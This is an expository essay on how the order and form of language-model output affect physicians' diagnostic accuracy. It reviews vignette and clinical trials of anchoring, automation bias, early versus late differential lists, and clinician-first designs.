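# Who answers first, and in what form: designs for physicians diagnosing with language models

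## How physicians reach a diagnosis and where a model can enter

A diagnosis explains what is wrong with a patient and guides the choice of treatment. Physicians can now type a case into a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, and get back a list of diseases with reasons for and against each. Researchers have begun to ask whether the physician or the model should answer first, whether the physician should have to ask for the model's output, and whether the model should give its own answer or comment on the physician's. Most of the experiments use vignettes, written patient cases that stand in for real encounters. How physicians diagnose without a model helps explain why these choices might matter.

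### From first guess to working diagnosis

The US National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a cycle. The clinician gathers information by interviewing the patient, examining them, ordering tests or consulting a colleague. The clinician then interprets the information, forms a working diagnosis, and repeats these steps until the explanation is good enough to act on. Treatment often starts while some doubt remains, and the patient's response to it is further evidence.

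The working diagnosis is usually a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings, ranked by likelihood. In an invented case, a 61-year-old man comes to an emergency department after two days of breathlessness, with sharp pain on the right side of his chest when he breathes in. He has a slight fever and had a knee replacement three weeks ago. A reasonable differential might put pneumonia first, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs) second and heart failure third.

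Physicians start this list before they have all the facts. In the 1970s psychologists watched physicians and students interview standardized patients while thinking aloud. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* recounts that the participants formed one or a few hypotheses early in the encounter, then asked questions to confirm or refute them. *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* (Elstein and Schwarz, 2002) explains that each hypothesis predicts further findings, which the physician then looks for. Pneumonia predicts a cough and crackling sounds over the lung, so the physician asks about phlegm and listens to the chest. An embolism may come with a swollen calf, and a scan can show it. Physicians don't look for the signs of a disease that isn't on their list.

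Students and experts both tested hypotheses to reach a diagnosis, but the experts had better hypotheses. Experienced physicians also skip this method much of the time because they recognise a familiar illness at a glance. Elstein and Schwarz think these physicians probably test hypotheses deliberately only when they find a case difficult.

Some direct evidence suggests that the first hypotheses shape the outcome. Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, cite an earlier study of theirs in which general practitioners (GPs) thought aloud over simulated cases. Those who did not mention cancer after reading a short description of the patient and the complaint were significantly less likely to diagnose it at the end, or to refer the patient to a specialist. This is a correlation, and a GP who knows more about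 cancer would probably be more likely both to mention it early and to diagnose it. But the finding fits the mechanism, and it suggests that how much a list of suggestions helps could depend on when the GP sees it.

### Anchoring, premature closure and automation bias

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first answer met, so that later evidence moves the judgment too little. "Too little" has an exact sense here, because Bayes's theorem fixes how far a finding ought to move an opinion:

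odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a finding is in patients who have the disease than in patients who do not. If the physician gives the man with the new knee a 10% chance of embolism, the odds are 1 to 9. A test result that is nine times as common in patients with an embolism as in those without makes the odds even, which is a 50% chance. A physician anchored on pneumonia might raise the estimate only to 20%. Elstein and Schwarz report that people typically shift too little from their starting point, whether they formed it themselves or it came with the problem. A model's answer would be a starting point of the second kind if the physician read it first.

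They also report the opposite effect, in which physicians give more weight to information that arrives late in a case than to information that arrives early. So we need experiments, not just general psychology, to determine whether a model's list will sway a physician more before or after the physician has thought about the case.

The best example of anchoring in real care is a study of triage notes. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) analysed 108,019 visits to US veterans' emergency departments by patients who had heart failure and came in short of breath. Before the physician saw the patient, a nurse had entered a reason for the visit, and in 4.1% of visits this entry mentioned heart failure. After adjustment for differences between the patients, physicians tested for pulmonary embolism in 8.8% of visits with the mention and 13.4%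 of those without, and when they did test, they began about 15 minutes later in visits with the mention. Yet embolism was about equally common in both groups over the following 30 days (1.2% and 1.1%), so the mention carried no information about embolism. The mentions were not assigned at random, and a patient who blames his heart may say so to both the nurse and the physician, so the study cannot prove that the note itself caused the anchoring. Ly and colleagues suggest that showing physicians symptoms instead of named diseases might weaken the effect, but a model that answers first shows them named diseases.

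Premature closure is accepting the first diagnosis that fits the facts without considering whether another fits better. The National Academies give the example of an emergency clinician who sees a patient with recent low back pain and immediately settles on a damaged spinal disc. Premature closure often occurs with anchoring, but an anchored physician may keep ordering tests and misjudge the results, while one who has closed the case early orders no more.

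Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, which discusses AI advice in hospitals, repeats a common division of the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where clinicians follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them to. A physician who orders no scan because a model left embolism off its list makes an error of omission.

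Machines were printing diagnoses long before language models existed. Most electrocardiographs, which record the heart's electrical activity, also print an interpretation. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, re-read 988 recordings from primary care in one Swedish region on which the software had reported one of these two rhythm disorders. The software was wrong on 89. The physician's own reading was on file for 77 of those, and in 36 of them (47%) the physician had accepted the error. Twelve patients started anti-clotting drugs, which carry a risk of bleeding, for a disorder they did not have. Automation bias may explain only some of these errors. Some of the false readings were hard to spot, and the study had no comparison group of physicians reading the same recordings without the printed interpretation,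 so lack of skill may also have contributed. In the nine cases where someone consulted a cardiologist, the cardiologist always corrected the software's error.

Elstein and Schwarz warned that nobody had established how common such errors are, and that expert reasoning is very likely right in most cases. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as biases do. This affects the design of any aid, because a physician who has never heard of a disease needs the model to name it, however carefully the order of answers is chosen.

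### The puzzle of the 2024 trial

If a model covers more diseases than a physician can keep in mind, access to it should help physicians diagnose. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) tested this at the end of 2023 with GPT-4, then among the strongest models available. The study randomised 50 US physicians, 26 fully trained and 24 in residency, to use their usual resources, such as Google and the reference work UpToDate, either alone or together with GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six vignettes. For each vignette, they wrote three candidate diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the answers.

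Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a modest benefit remains possible. Goh and colleagues also ran the vignettes through GPT-4 three times without a physician, using a prompt they had refined beforehand. GPT-4's median score was 92%, well above that of the physicians who had access to it. Its adjusted lead over the physicians with conventional resources was 16 points (interval 2 to 30).

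The gap is striking, but it should not be read as a gap in finding the right disease. Everett, Bunning and colleagues later reused the cases and scoring to compare the two orders of answering. Their paper, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, describes a 19-point scale on which the final diagnosis earns only two points. Most of the rest are for listing plausible candidates and the findings for and against them. A chatbot easily writes these out in full, while a physician with limited time may not, so some of the 16 points could reflect thoroughness.

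Even with that discount, the result needs explaining. The physicians may have asked poor questions because they had no training in prompting, which is the explanation Goh and colleagues lean towards. They may also have read the right answer and not believed it, or turned to the model only after making up their minds. The trial cannot separate these explanations, because it left each physician free to decide when and how to use the model. All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived used it in some way. Sánchez describes the trial as the only randomised one of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but this overlooks the later trial by Everett and colleagues, which began from this puzzle.

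### Order, display and role

What Goh and colleagues left open, a designer can fix, and the man with the new knee will serve to show how.

One design choice is whether the physician or the model answers first. In the model-first order, the physician reads the model's differential before recording one. If the model ranks embolism first, the physician considers the case with embolism already in mind, which helps if the model is right and may anchor the physician if it is wrong. Concurrent use, where the physician sees the model's output while still reasoning about the case, is a form of the model-first order. In the clinician-first order, the physician writes down a differential, such as "pneumonia, embolism, heart failure", then sees the model's list and may revise. Because the first answer is on record, researchers can count how many wrong diagnoses the physician corrected after seeing the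 model's output and how many correct ones the physician changed to wrong ones.

Another design choice is when to display the model's list of diagnoses. Under default display, the list appears in the patient's record without anyone asking. Under on-request display, the physician has to press a button or type a question, and a physician who is sure the patient has pneumonia may never do so. The physicians who most need a second opinion could then be the least likely to get one, though on-request display would also spare physicians interruptions over cases they had right.

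The remaining choice is whether the model supplies its own differential or criticises the physician's. A critique might point out that a recent knee operation fits embolism better than pneumonia, and that none of the planned tests would detect a clot. Goh and colleagues suggested that a model that pointed out features that do not fit the differential might help more than one used as a plain chatbot. A critique design requires the physician to go first. It also shows the model the physician's opinion, which the model may echo as if it had reached it independently.

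In these terms, the 2024 trial tested on-request display and left both order and role to the physician.

### Two meanings of "early"

Studies of diagnostic aids often describe advice as early or late. "Early" can mean before the evidence is available or before the physician has formed a judgment.

In the prototype that Kostopoulou and colleagues tested in 2017, as soon as the GP entered the reason for the visit, such as "abdominal pain", the system showed a list of 16 to 22 possible diagnoses chosen to suit the patient's age and sex. The GP had not yet sought further information or given a diagnosis, so the list could change which questions the GP asked. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians could read the whole case, including test results, whether they saw the model's opinion before or after giving their own. A list shown after the information has been gathered can add a forgotten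 disease or change the weight a physician gives to a finding, but it cannot change which questions were asked.

The confusion does harm when a single comparison changes both. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, showed some GPs a list before they gathered further information and others a list after they had given a diagnosis. If the early group does better, it may be because the list guided their questions or because they had not yet committed to an answer. These explanations lead to different designs for the breathless man. If the first is right, the list should appear at triage, while there is still time to ask about his calf. If the second is right, it could wait until every result is in, provided the physician has not yet written anything down.

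### What a vignette study can measure

Vignettes suit this kind of research because the right answer is known and every physician sees the same patient. Researchers can also randomly assign physicians to designs and test the model alone on the same cases. Little of this is possible on a ward. When two groups read the same cases under different designs, the difference between their scores is informative even if neither score would hold in a clinic.

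Clinicians had already done much of the diagnostic work in the vignettes that Goh and colleagues used. They had chosen and summarised the findings, so the physicians in the study did not have to interview or examine anyone, or decide which tests to order, before first naming a disease. The researchers avoided simplistic and exceedingly rare cases, and replaced telltale terms with plain descriptions ("purple, red, lacy rash" for livedo reticularis). These choices make the cases a good test of reasoning but a poor guide to error rates in ordinary practice. Everett and colleagues add that models have often trained on text containing structured cases of this kind, so they may perform better on them than in real encounters.

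Some studies are closer to practice. In the 2017 simulation, 34 GPs questioned actors in a mock consulting room during ten-minute appointments, so they had to find the evidence themselves. They could not examine the patients, but they received the findings of any examination they named. Ly and colleagues studied real patients and real delays but could not control who received which label.

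## When the model answers first

Suppose the man with the new knee has said only that he is short of breath, and the physician's screen already shows a list that includes pulmonary embolism. Physicians hold only a few hypotheses in mind at once, and reading a disease's name puts it among them. Naming alternatives may also make a physician less confident in the leading diagnosis. For example, a physician might give pneumonia a 70% chance and leave 30% for "something else". *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which people gave the leading diagnosis a lower probability when the "something else" was spelled out.

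The list also affects what physicians ask, because they look for signs of the diseases they have in mind. It can widen or narrow their search, depending on which diseases it includes. If it shows only pneumonia, it gives the physician no reason to ask about the calf.

### The trial of early suggestions

The trial by Everett and colleagues and the PULSE study compared the two orders directly, but the case for letting the machine answer first began with older software. In Kostopoulou and colleagues' trial of early and late lists, 297 GPs in England diagnosed nine simulated patients online while on the phone to a researcher. The patients had chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness, and in every case a disease more common than the correct diagnosis could explain some of the symptoms. For example, a pulmonary embolism could be mistaken for a chest infection, and ovarian cancer for irritable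 bowel syndrome. The GP read a short introduction to each patient and then asked any questions they liked. For each question, the researcher chose a prepared answer, which appeared on the GP's screen.

A control group worked without help. The early group saw a list of possible diagnoses right after the introduction. DXplain, a diagnostic program for general internal medicine, had produced the lists from each patient's background and complaint, and two GPs on the team had checked them. The lists averaged 17 diagnoses and always included the correct one. Each GP saw the diagnoses in a random order, because the researchers feared that GPs would ignore those low on the list. The list stayed up for at least 20 seconds, and the GP had to confirm having read it before it disappeared. The GP could bring it back with a button.

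The late group asked their questions and entered a diagnosis and a plan before seeing the list. After seeing it, they could ask more questions and change the diagnosis or plan. Their list was shorter because the researchers removed diagnoses that the GP's questions had already ruled out. For instance, a GP who had learned that the chest wall was not tender did not see costochondritis, an inflammation of the rib cartilage, on the list.

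Kostopoulou and colleagues included the late group because most diagnostic programs worked in roughly this way, and they expected it to do poorly. Physicians rarely opened such programs unprompted, and advice based on what a physician has already gathered can repeat the physician's mistakes. A GP who suspects pneumonia may never look at the calf, or may explain away the swelling, and the program then has little evidence of an embolism. The researchers also expected a GP who had settled on an explanation to be less open to another. Only this last problem could do much damage in the trial, where a diagnosis stayed on the late list if the GP failed to ask the relevant question.

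The GPs were right in 63% of cases without help, 69% with early lists and 65% with late ones. Early lists multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.31 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). The odds ratio for late lists was 1.10 (0.88 to 1.37), which is compatible with no effect. The early gain is about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients, although the interval runs from 9 to 146. Kostopoulou and colleagues did not detect any dependence on the difficulty of the case or the GP's experience.

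Both odds ratios compare a list with no list. The accuracy intervals for the early and late groups overlap (66% to 73% and 62% to 70%), so the trial is stronger evidence that early lists help than that they help more than late lists.

The trial also doesn't show how an early list works. If it changes how GPs search for information, we might expect the early group to ask more questions or take longer. Kostopoulou and colleagues detected no difference in either, but GPs can ask the same number of questions about different things, which a count would miss.

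### The list in a consulting room

The same group repeated the trial in Greece (*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians*), and accuracy rose again. They then built the early list into a working patient record for the 2017 simulation with actors. Each of the 34 GPs saw six patients with their usual software and, on a later day, six others with the tool. Kostopoulou and colleagues found the working diagnosis was right in 49.5% of consultations without the tool and 58.3% with it (odds ratio 1.41, interval 1.13 to 1.77). GPs managed 66% of patients appropriately with the tool, up from 59% without it. They also ordered about 0.3 more tests per patient and took about 40 seconds longer with the tool, but both differences could be due to chance.

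The tool always came second, so practice could explain some of the gain. Kostopoulou and colleagues checked whether GPs improved from one patient to the next within each session, found no significant trend, and concluded that the tool alone was responsible. That conclusion is too confident, because the data don't rule out a practice effect. The odds ratios for each further patient were 1.10 and 1.13, and improvement at that rate over six patients would be as large as the effect attributed to the tool.

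Kourtidis and colleagues describe a later analysis of the notes from these consultations. Without the tool, GPs recorded mostly observations related to their final diagnosis. With it, they also recorded observations relevant to other diseases, as we would expect if the list changed the questions they asked. But the tool also changed how GPs took notes. Clicking on a suggested disease brought up its symptoms for the GP to mark as present or absent, and GPs coded about 12 items per patient with the tool, compared with fewer than two without it. GPs might have made some of the extra observations without the tool but not recorded them.

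### Looking for the mechanism

Kourtidis and colleagues ran three experiments to test how an early list affects a physician's reasoning. They expected the list to make physicians less certain of their first hypothesis, so that they would search more widely and change their diagnosis more often.

In the first experiment, 194 family physicians read brief descriptions of two patients, typed a diagnosis for each and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. For one patient, they then saw a list of 18 or 23 suggestions. After further, ambiguous findings, certainty had fallen by 1.0 point with the list and 0.7 without it, and physicians had changed their diagnosis in 50% of cases with the list and 47% without it. Neither difference was significant. Some physicians complained that the list was long, distracting and confusing.

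The second experiment, with 248 physicians, used a shorter list of 12. Physicians could request up to seven more facts about the patient, all designed to be neutral. They requested about as many with the list as without it, but they rated the facts as more supportive of their first diagnosis when they had seen the list. This was the opposite of what the researchers expected. Kourtidis and colleagues suspected that physicians had found their own diagnosis among the suggestions and taken this as confirmation.

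So in the third experiment they recruited new physicians and took the most likely diagnosis off the list. Among those who had started with that diagnosis, 18.9% later changed it, compared with 9.4% of physicians in the second experiment who had seen it on the list and 18.0% of those who had seen no list. This fits the suspicion, although the comparison is between physicians recruited separately. It also gives no sign that the shortened list made physicians more willing to reconsider, since those who saw it changed their diagnosis about as often as those who saw no list. Because the extra facts were neutral, a change of diagnosis was not necessarily an improvement.

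These results may be weak evidence about the model-first order, because the physicians saw the list early in the case but after they had typed a diagnosis and a certainty rating. Kourtidis and colleagues acknowledge that committing to an answer first may have made physicians less willing to change it. If the GPs in the earlier trials benefited because they had not yet recorded an answer, these experiments removed the source of the benefit they were meant to explain.

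### Isabel, early and late

Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021), in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, found contrary evidence. They gave 190 Canadian medical students, residents and practising physicians 16 written cases and access to Isabel, a commercial program that lists diagnoses based on the patient details and symptoms a user enters. Everyone first read the patient's age, sex and main complaint and wrote a differential. The early group then consulted Isabel and revised their list, then read the rest of the case and revised it again. The late group read the rest of the case and revised their list before consulting Isabel.

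Isabel lengthened the differential by an average of 2.3 diagnoses in the early group and 0.9 in the late group. But the late group's final list included the correct diagnosis more often, in 30% of cases compared with 25% (a difference of 5 percentage points, interval 1 to 8).

The experiment had no group without Isabel, but the late group's lists just before they consulted it can serve as a rough substitute. By then these participants had read the whole case unaided:

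| | Whole case read, no Isabel yet (late group) | Final list, Isabel used early | Final list, Isabel used late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 13% | 24% | 26% |
| Residents | 25% | 27% | 34% |
| Practising physicians | 25% | 25% | 30% |

*Share of cases with the correct diagnosis anywhere on the list, from Sibbald and colleagues.*

On this reading, early use helped students a lot but didn't help practising physicians. Perhaps the experienced physicians would have thought of Isabel's useful suggestions anyway once they had the full case.

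Early lists may have done better in the GP trial and worse here because the GPs chose their own questions, so an early list could guide them. Sibbald's participants all read the same text, whatever diseases they had in mind. If early lists work mainly by guiding the search, they should help less in that setting, and they did. Other explanations are possible. Late users could give Isabel more symptoms, so it may have returned better lists. Both groups had also written their own differential before they saw any suggestions. Sibbald and colleagues point out that their participants were refining a list, whereas the late GPs had to abandon a diagnosis, which may be harder.

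The researchers' expectations seem to have changed too. In the trial's entry in the public ISRCTN registry, *Reducing errors made by clinicians when making a diagnosis*, they predicted the largest improvements from early use, but in the published paper they hypothesized that late use would improve accuracy.

Isabel has also been tested on 1,204 real patients in four Swiss emergency departments, who had abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague complaints such as weakness. *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) compared alternating periods with and without it. In the Isabel periods, nurses urged physicians to consult it right after taking the history and examining the patient, before ordering further tests. The researchers counted patients who had a sign of a possible diagnostic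 problem within two weeks, such as a changed diagnosis, an unplanned return to care or death. The share was 18% both with and without Isabel (odds ratio 0.96, interval 0.71 to 1.3).

This outcome is an imprecise measure, since patients return to care for many reasons. When specialists reviewed 50 of the records with such a sign, they found a missed opportunity to diagnose in only 54%. The list also arrived too late to affect the history, and most physicians must have had a diagnosis in mind by then. The trial therefore leaves open whether a list shown on the patient's arrival would help, but it suggests that the gains of 7 to 9 points that Sibbald and colleagues measured on written cases may not carry over to patients.

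### When the first answer is a single one

Physicians often receive a first answer from a colleague. For example, a GP may name a suspected disease when referring a patient to hospital. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question*, tested how this affects the physician who reads the referral letter. Dutch medical interns diagnosed six invented patients from such letters. Two letters gave only the main complaint, two added a correct diagnosis and two added a plausible but wrong one. The interns listed an average of 1.85 alternative diagnoses when the letter included no diagnosis, 1.52 when the included diagnosis was correct and 1.42 when it was wrong.

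So a single suggested diagnosis shortened the interns' differentials whether or not it was correct, whereas Isabel's longer lists had lengthened them. But the interns' accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions. They averaged 0.46 out of 1 with no suggestion, 0.57 with a correct one and 0.51 with a wrong one. With 39 interns in the analysis, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. It is also unclear how much the shorter lists matter, because the interns may have left out diseases they had considered and dismissed. Staal and colleagues asked for the alternatives only after the interns had diagnosed all six patients, to avoid prompting extra reflection.

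A correct suggestion can also name a disease the reader would not have thought of. One patient had a twisted ovary, which is easy to mistake for appendicitis. Two of 12 interns recognised it without a suggestion, and six of 12 did with the correct one. These numbers are tiny, though, and interns did worse with the correct suggestion when the patient had heart failure. All 12 were right without a suggestion, compared with 11 of the 16 whose letter named the disease.

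In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw an AI system's output together with the image, while the other eight gave a provisional reading before seeing it. The first group agreed with the AI on 91% of findings and was 91% accurate. The second group agreed with it on 89% and was 90% accurate. The AI alone was 94% accurate. Because only 7% of the possible findings were present, both groups were bound to agree with the AI most of the time, so the small gaps understate how differently they behaved.

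The clearest sign of anchoring comes from the red flag that the system added when its confidence in a finding, shown as a percentage, was 60% or above. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below this threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who had read the image first reported 25% and 40%. The system's confidence is nearly the same on either side of the threshold, so the flag itself probably accounts for much of the jump, which was larger for radiologists who saw the output from the start.

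Whether this pull is harmful depends on how often the system is right. On the findings that radiologists seldom dispute, seeing the output first raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the system was correct and lowered it from 66% to 62% when it was wrong. If the system is right a fraction *p* of the time, the net gain in percentage points from showing it first is

2*p* − 4(1 − *p*)

which is positive when *p* is above two-thirds. The estimates behind this are rough, and it counts every error as equally serious. Still, it shows why anchoring on a good system can pay on average. Reading first had a cost as well. Those radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, about 5% of the ones on which they and the system disagreed. They avoided some of its errors largely by ignoring it.

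Seeing the flag first also made less difference when the flagged finding needed urgent care. The two groups reported nearly the same share of these findings (67% and 65%). Of the other flagged findings, radiologists who saw the flag first reported 76% and the others 65%. Perhaps the radiologists looked harder when a mistake could kill the animal. But they were answering yes or no to a fixed set of questions, so the experiment could not show whether the order of answers affects how often a physician with an open differential fails to think of the disease.

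*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) found no support, in a related task, for the idea that several suggestions are safer than one. In the study, 228 US critical care physicians chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The advice came from an AI system that was not a language model and did badly on these difficult cases. Physicians chose optimally 56.3% of the time with a single recommendation, 47.9% with two or three options to consider, and 47.1% with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant. Always following the single recommendation would have been optimal only 31.8% of the time, so the physicians didn't just copy it.

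Many of the physicians improved on a poor recommendation by choosing a slightly different dose. A diagnosis can't be adjusted this way, because there is nothing halfway between pneumonia and embolism. A complaint from one physician who saw several options is more relevant to diagnosis: "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." A short list of the model's top diagnoses can steer a physician as strongly as a single answer and can be harder to use.

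### Is a language model's answer like the GPs' list?

A typical language model's answer lacks almost every feature that might have made the early list work. The instructions for a model-first design in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) have the model read the full case, rank the possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, recommend up to seven next steps, and invite the clinician to discuss them. The GPs in the 2014 trial saw about 17 diagnoses, in no particular order and without reasons, before they had asked any questions. Their list only gave them diagnoses to consider, whereas a ranked answer also indicates which are more likely. Its first line is close to the single suggestion in a referral letter.

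Showing the model's reasons could strengthen or weaken the pull of its answer. A fluent argument for pneumonia may persuade a physician who would have dismissed the diagnosis alone, but the findings against it give the physician something to check. *DiagLink* (2026) describes a system built on a language model that shows physicians preliminary diagnoses together with the reasoning and the patient's history. The paper concludes from 12 scenario cases that the system causes no noticeable anchoring, and it credits the visible reasoning with reducing the risk. Physicians' trust in the system's diagnoses averaged 81 when these were correct and 30 when they were not. This is encouraging, but a physician can rightly distrust the model's first choice and still fail to think of a disease that the model left out.

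That risk hardly arose in the GP trials, because the researchers made sure the correct diagnosis was on every list. For the man with the new knee, the list might omit his embolism. A list of 17 diagnoses is more likely to include it than a list of three, though some physicians will find 17 too many to be useful.

Ranking does not necessarily eliminate the benefit. The 2017 tool grouped diseases by how common they are and reordered them as the GP entered findings, and accuracy still appeared to improve. But the GP had already begun asking questions by the time the order reflected the patient's own symptoms.

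A designer could also ask a language model for a broad, unranked set of possibilities, without arguments, as soon as the patient's age, sex and complaint are known. This would be much closer to the early list, and the evidence from the GP trials supports it more directly than it supports showing physicians the model's best answer first.

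## When the physician commits to a diagnosis first

Software can enforce the clinician-first order by hiding the model's list until the physician has entered a differential, then locking that entry. If the model ranks embolism first for the man with the new knee, the physician can move it up or keep the original order in a second entry, which guides the man's care.

The physician records one diagnosis in some studies and three in others, and some studies also collect a confidence rating. In the simplest version, the model receives only the case, so it cannot copy the physician's answer.

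Supporters expect this procedure to keep the physician's first judgment independent, because the physician records it before seeing the model's answer. If both name embolism, their agreement is stronger evidence than if one had read the other's answer. Supporters also expect the physician to compare the two answers instead of accepting one. A physician who has written "pneumonia" and then reads "embolism" has a reason to ask which findings favour each disease.

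Some evidence supports the worry behind this design. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes research in which people deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgment. The researchers had not expected the effect to be so clear in experienced clinicians. But deference does harm only when the model is wrong, so the case for committing first depends on whether it improves accuracy.

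### Cognitive forcing

Asking the physician to answer first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick, intuitive decision and makes the person think it through. Medicine used such steps, including checklists and diagnostic time-outs, before it had AI advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested them with people working with an AI.

The 199 participants were online workers, not physicians. Each saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, picking both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. It identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time; the rest of the time, it overlooked that ingredient and picked another.

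Buçinca and colleagues compared three forcing designs. Participants decided first and could revise after seeing the AI's suggestion, had to press a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it. Two other designs showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and a sixth condition had no AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
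| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

*Share of answers that named the right ingredient to remove, from Buçinca and colleagues.*

Participants followed wrong AI suggestions 64% of the time when they saw them immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing design. That is an improvement, but people with no AI still did far better on these questions. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that participants chose correctly about 72% of the time after a right suggestion shown immediately, and about 67% with forcing. The forcing designs may have made people a little more sceptical of good advice as well as bad.

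The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, and the main results pool them, so the experiment is weaker evidence for deciding first than later papers sometimes suggest. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a 2026 study of face matching, cites it as preliminary evidence that an independent decision reduces overreliance, but the button and the 30-second wait may have contributed as much to the reduction.

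Forcing was also unpopular, and participants handled wrong suggestions best in the designs they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy effortful thinking seemed to benefit more. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11%, while the rise among other participants, from 3% to 6%, could be due to chance.

### Corrections and losses

Overall accuracy can stay the same even when a design corrects some diagnoses and makes others wrong. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of initially wrong diagnoses that become right after the physician sees the model's output. The misleading rate, *m*, is the share of initially right diagnoses that become wrong.

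Let *a* be the physician's unaided accuracy. Of all cases, a fraction *a* start out right, and a share 1 − *m* of those stay right. The remaining 1 − *a* start out wrong, and a share *c* of those become right. Adding the two groups gives

assisted accuracy = *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Suppose a physician diagnoses 60 of 100 cases correctly, with *c* = 0.40 and *m* = 0.10. The model's output rescues 16 of the 40 wrong diagnoses and spoils 6 of the 60 right ones, which leaves 70 right. The benefit vanishes when losses equal rescues, or

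*m* = *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*

which here is about 0.27. A better physician can afford fewer losses. With *a* = 0.90 and the same *c*, the break-even point drops to about 0.04, so the *m* of 0.10 that was tolerable before would now lower accuracy from 90% to 85%.

Both rates depend on the physician as well as the model. To correct a diagnosis, the model has to be right where the physician is wrong, and the physician has to believe its answer. A value of *c* measured with one model on one set of cases may therefore not hold for another model or other cases.

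Both rates can be measured only if the physician commits to a diagnosis before seeing the model's list. If a physician reads the list first and ends up with embolism, nobody can tell whether that physician would have reached embolism unaided. A control group without the model can be used to estimate *a*, but comparing the groups then gives only the net change, (1 − *a*)*c* − *am*, which isn't enough to determine both *c* and *m*. With *a* = 0.60, a gain of 10 points could mean *c* = 0.40 and *m* = 0.10, or *c* = 0.25 and *m* = 0. A hospital would want to know which, because physicians who abandon right diagnoses need different help from physicians who ignore good advice.

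Even studies that record first answers sometimes publish only averages. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound and decided whether to recommend a biopsy. They were right 69.8% of the time before seeing the AI's output and 69.2% after. These averages could result from almost nobody changing their mind, or from operators correcting 30% of their errors and abandoning 14% of their right decisions. The review recommends recording the initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and examining changes in both directions.

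### Kidney disease and rare bone disease

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, used this order with difficult kidney cases. They randomised 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, to work without AI (44) or with GPT-5 (53). Participants completed up to ten vignettes each, giving 556 case evaluations. Those in the AI group gave their diagnoses, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise their answers. They could not ask the model questions.

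Participants included the right disease in their top three diagnoses in 37.2% of evaluations without AI and 57.5% with it (odds ratio 2.8, 95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.2). GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. The control group had no reference sources, while the control group in Goh and colleagues' trial had its usual ones, which may partly explain why this trial found a benefit and the earlier one did not.

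Within the AI group, accuracy rose from 25.4% before the suggestion to 57.5% after it. Assuming almost no losses, the formula gives a correction rate of about 0.43. Bentegeac and colleagues report a related figure that counts only the cases where GPT-5 could have helped. When a participant was wrong and GPT-5 was right, the participant corrected the answer on 85 of 178 occasions (48%). On the other 93, physicians had the right diagnosis on the screen and did not adopt it. Some may have anchored on the answer they had just recorded, which would be a drawback of committing first. We can't tell from this trial, because it had no group that saw the model's answer first, unlike Everett and colleagues' trial and the PULSE study.

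Only 1 of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. How strongly this shows resistance to bad advice depends on how many of the 69 were followed by a wrong suggestion, and that number may have been much smaller. The AI group produced roughly half of the 556 evaluations, and a quarter of its first answers were right, which comes to about 70. So the 69 seem to be all of the group's initially right answers, including those where GPT-5 agreed with the physician.

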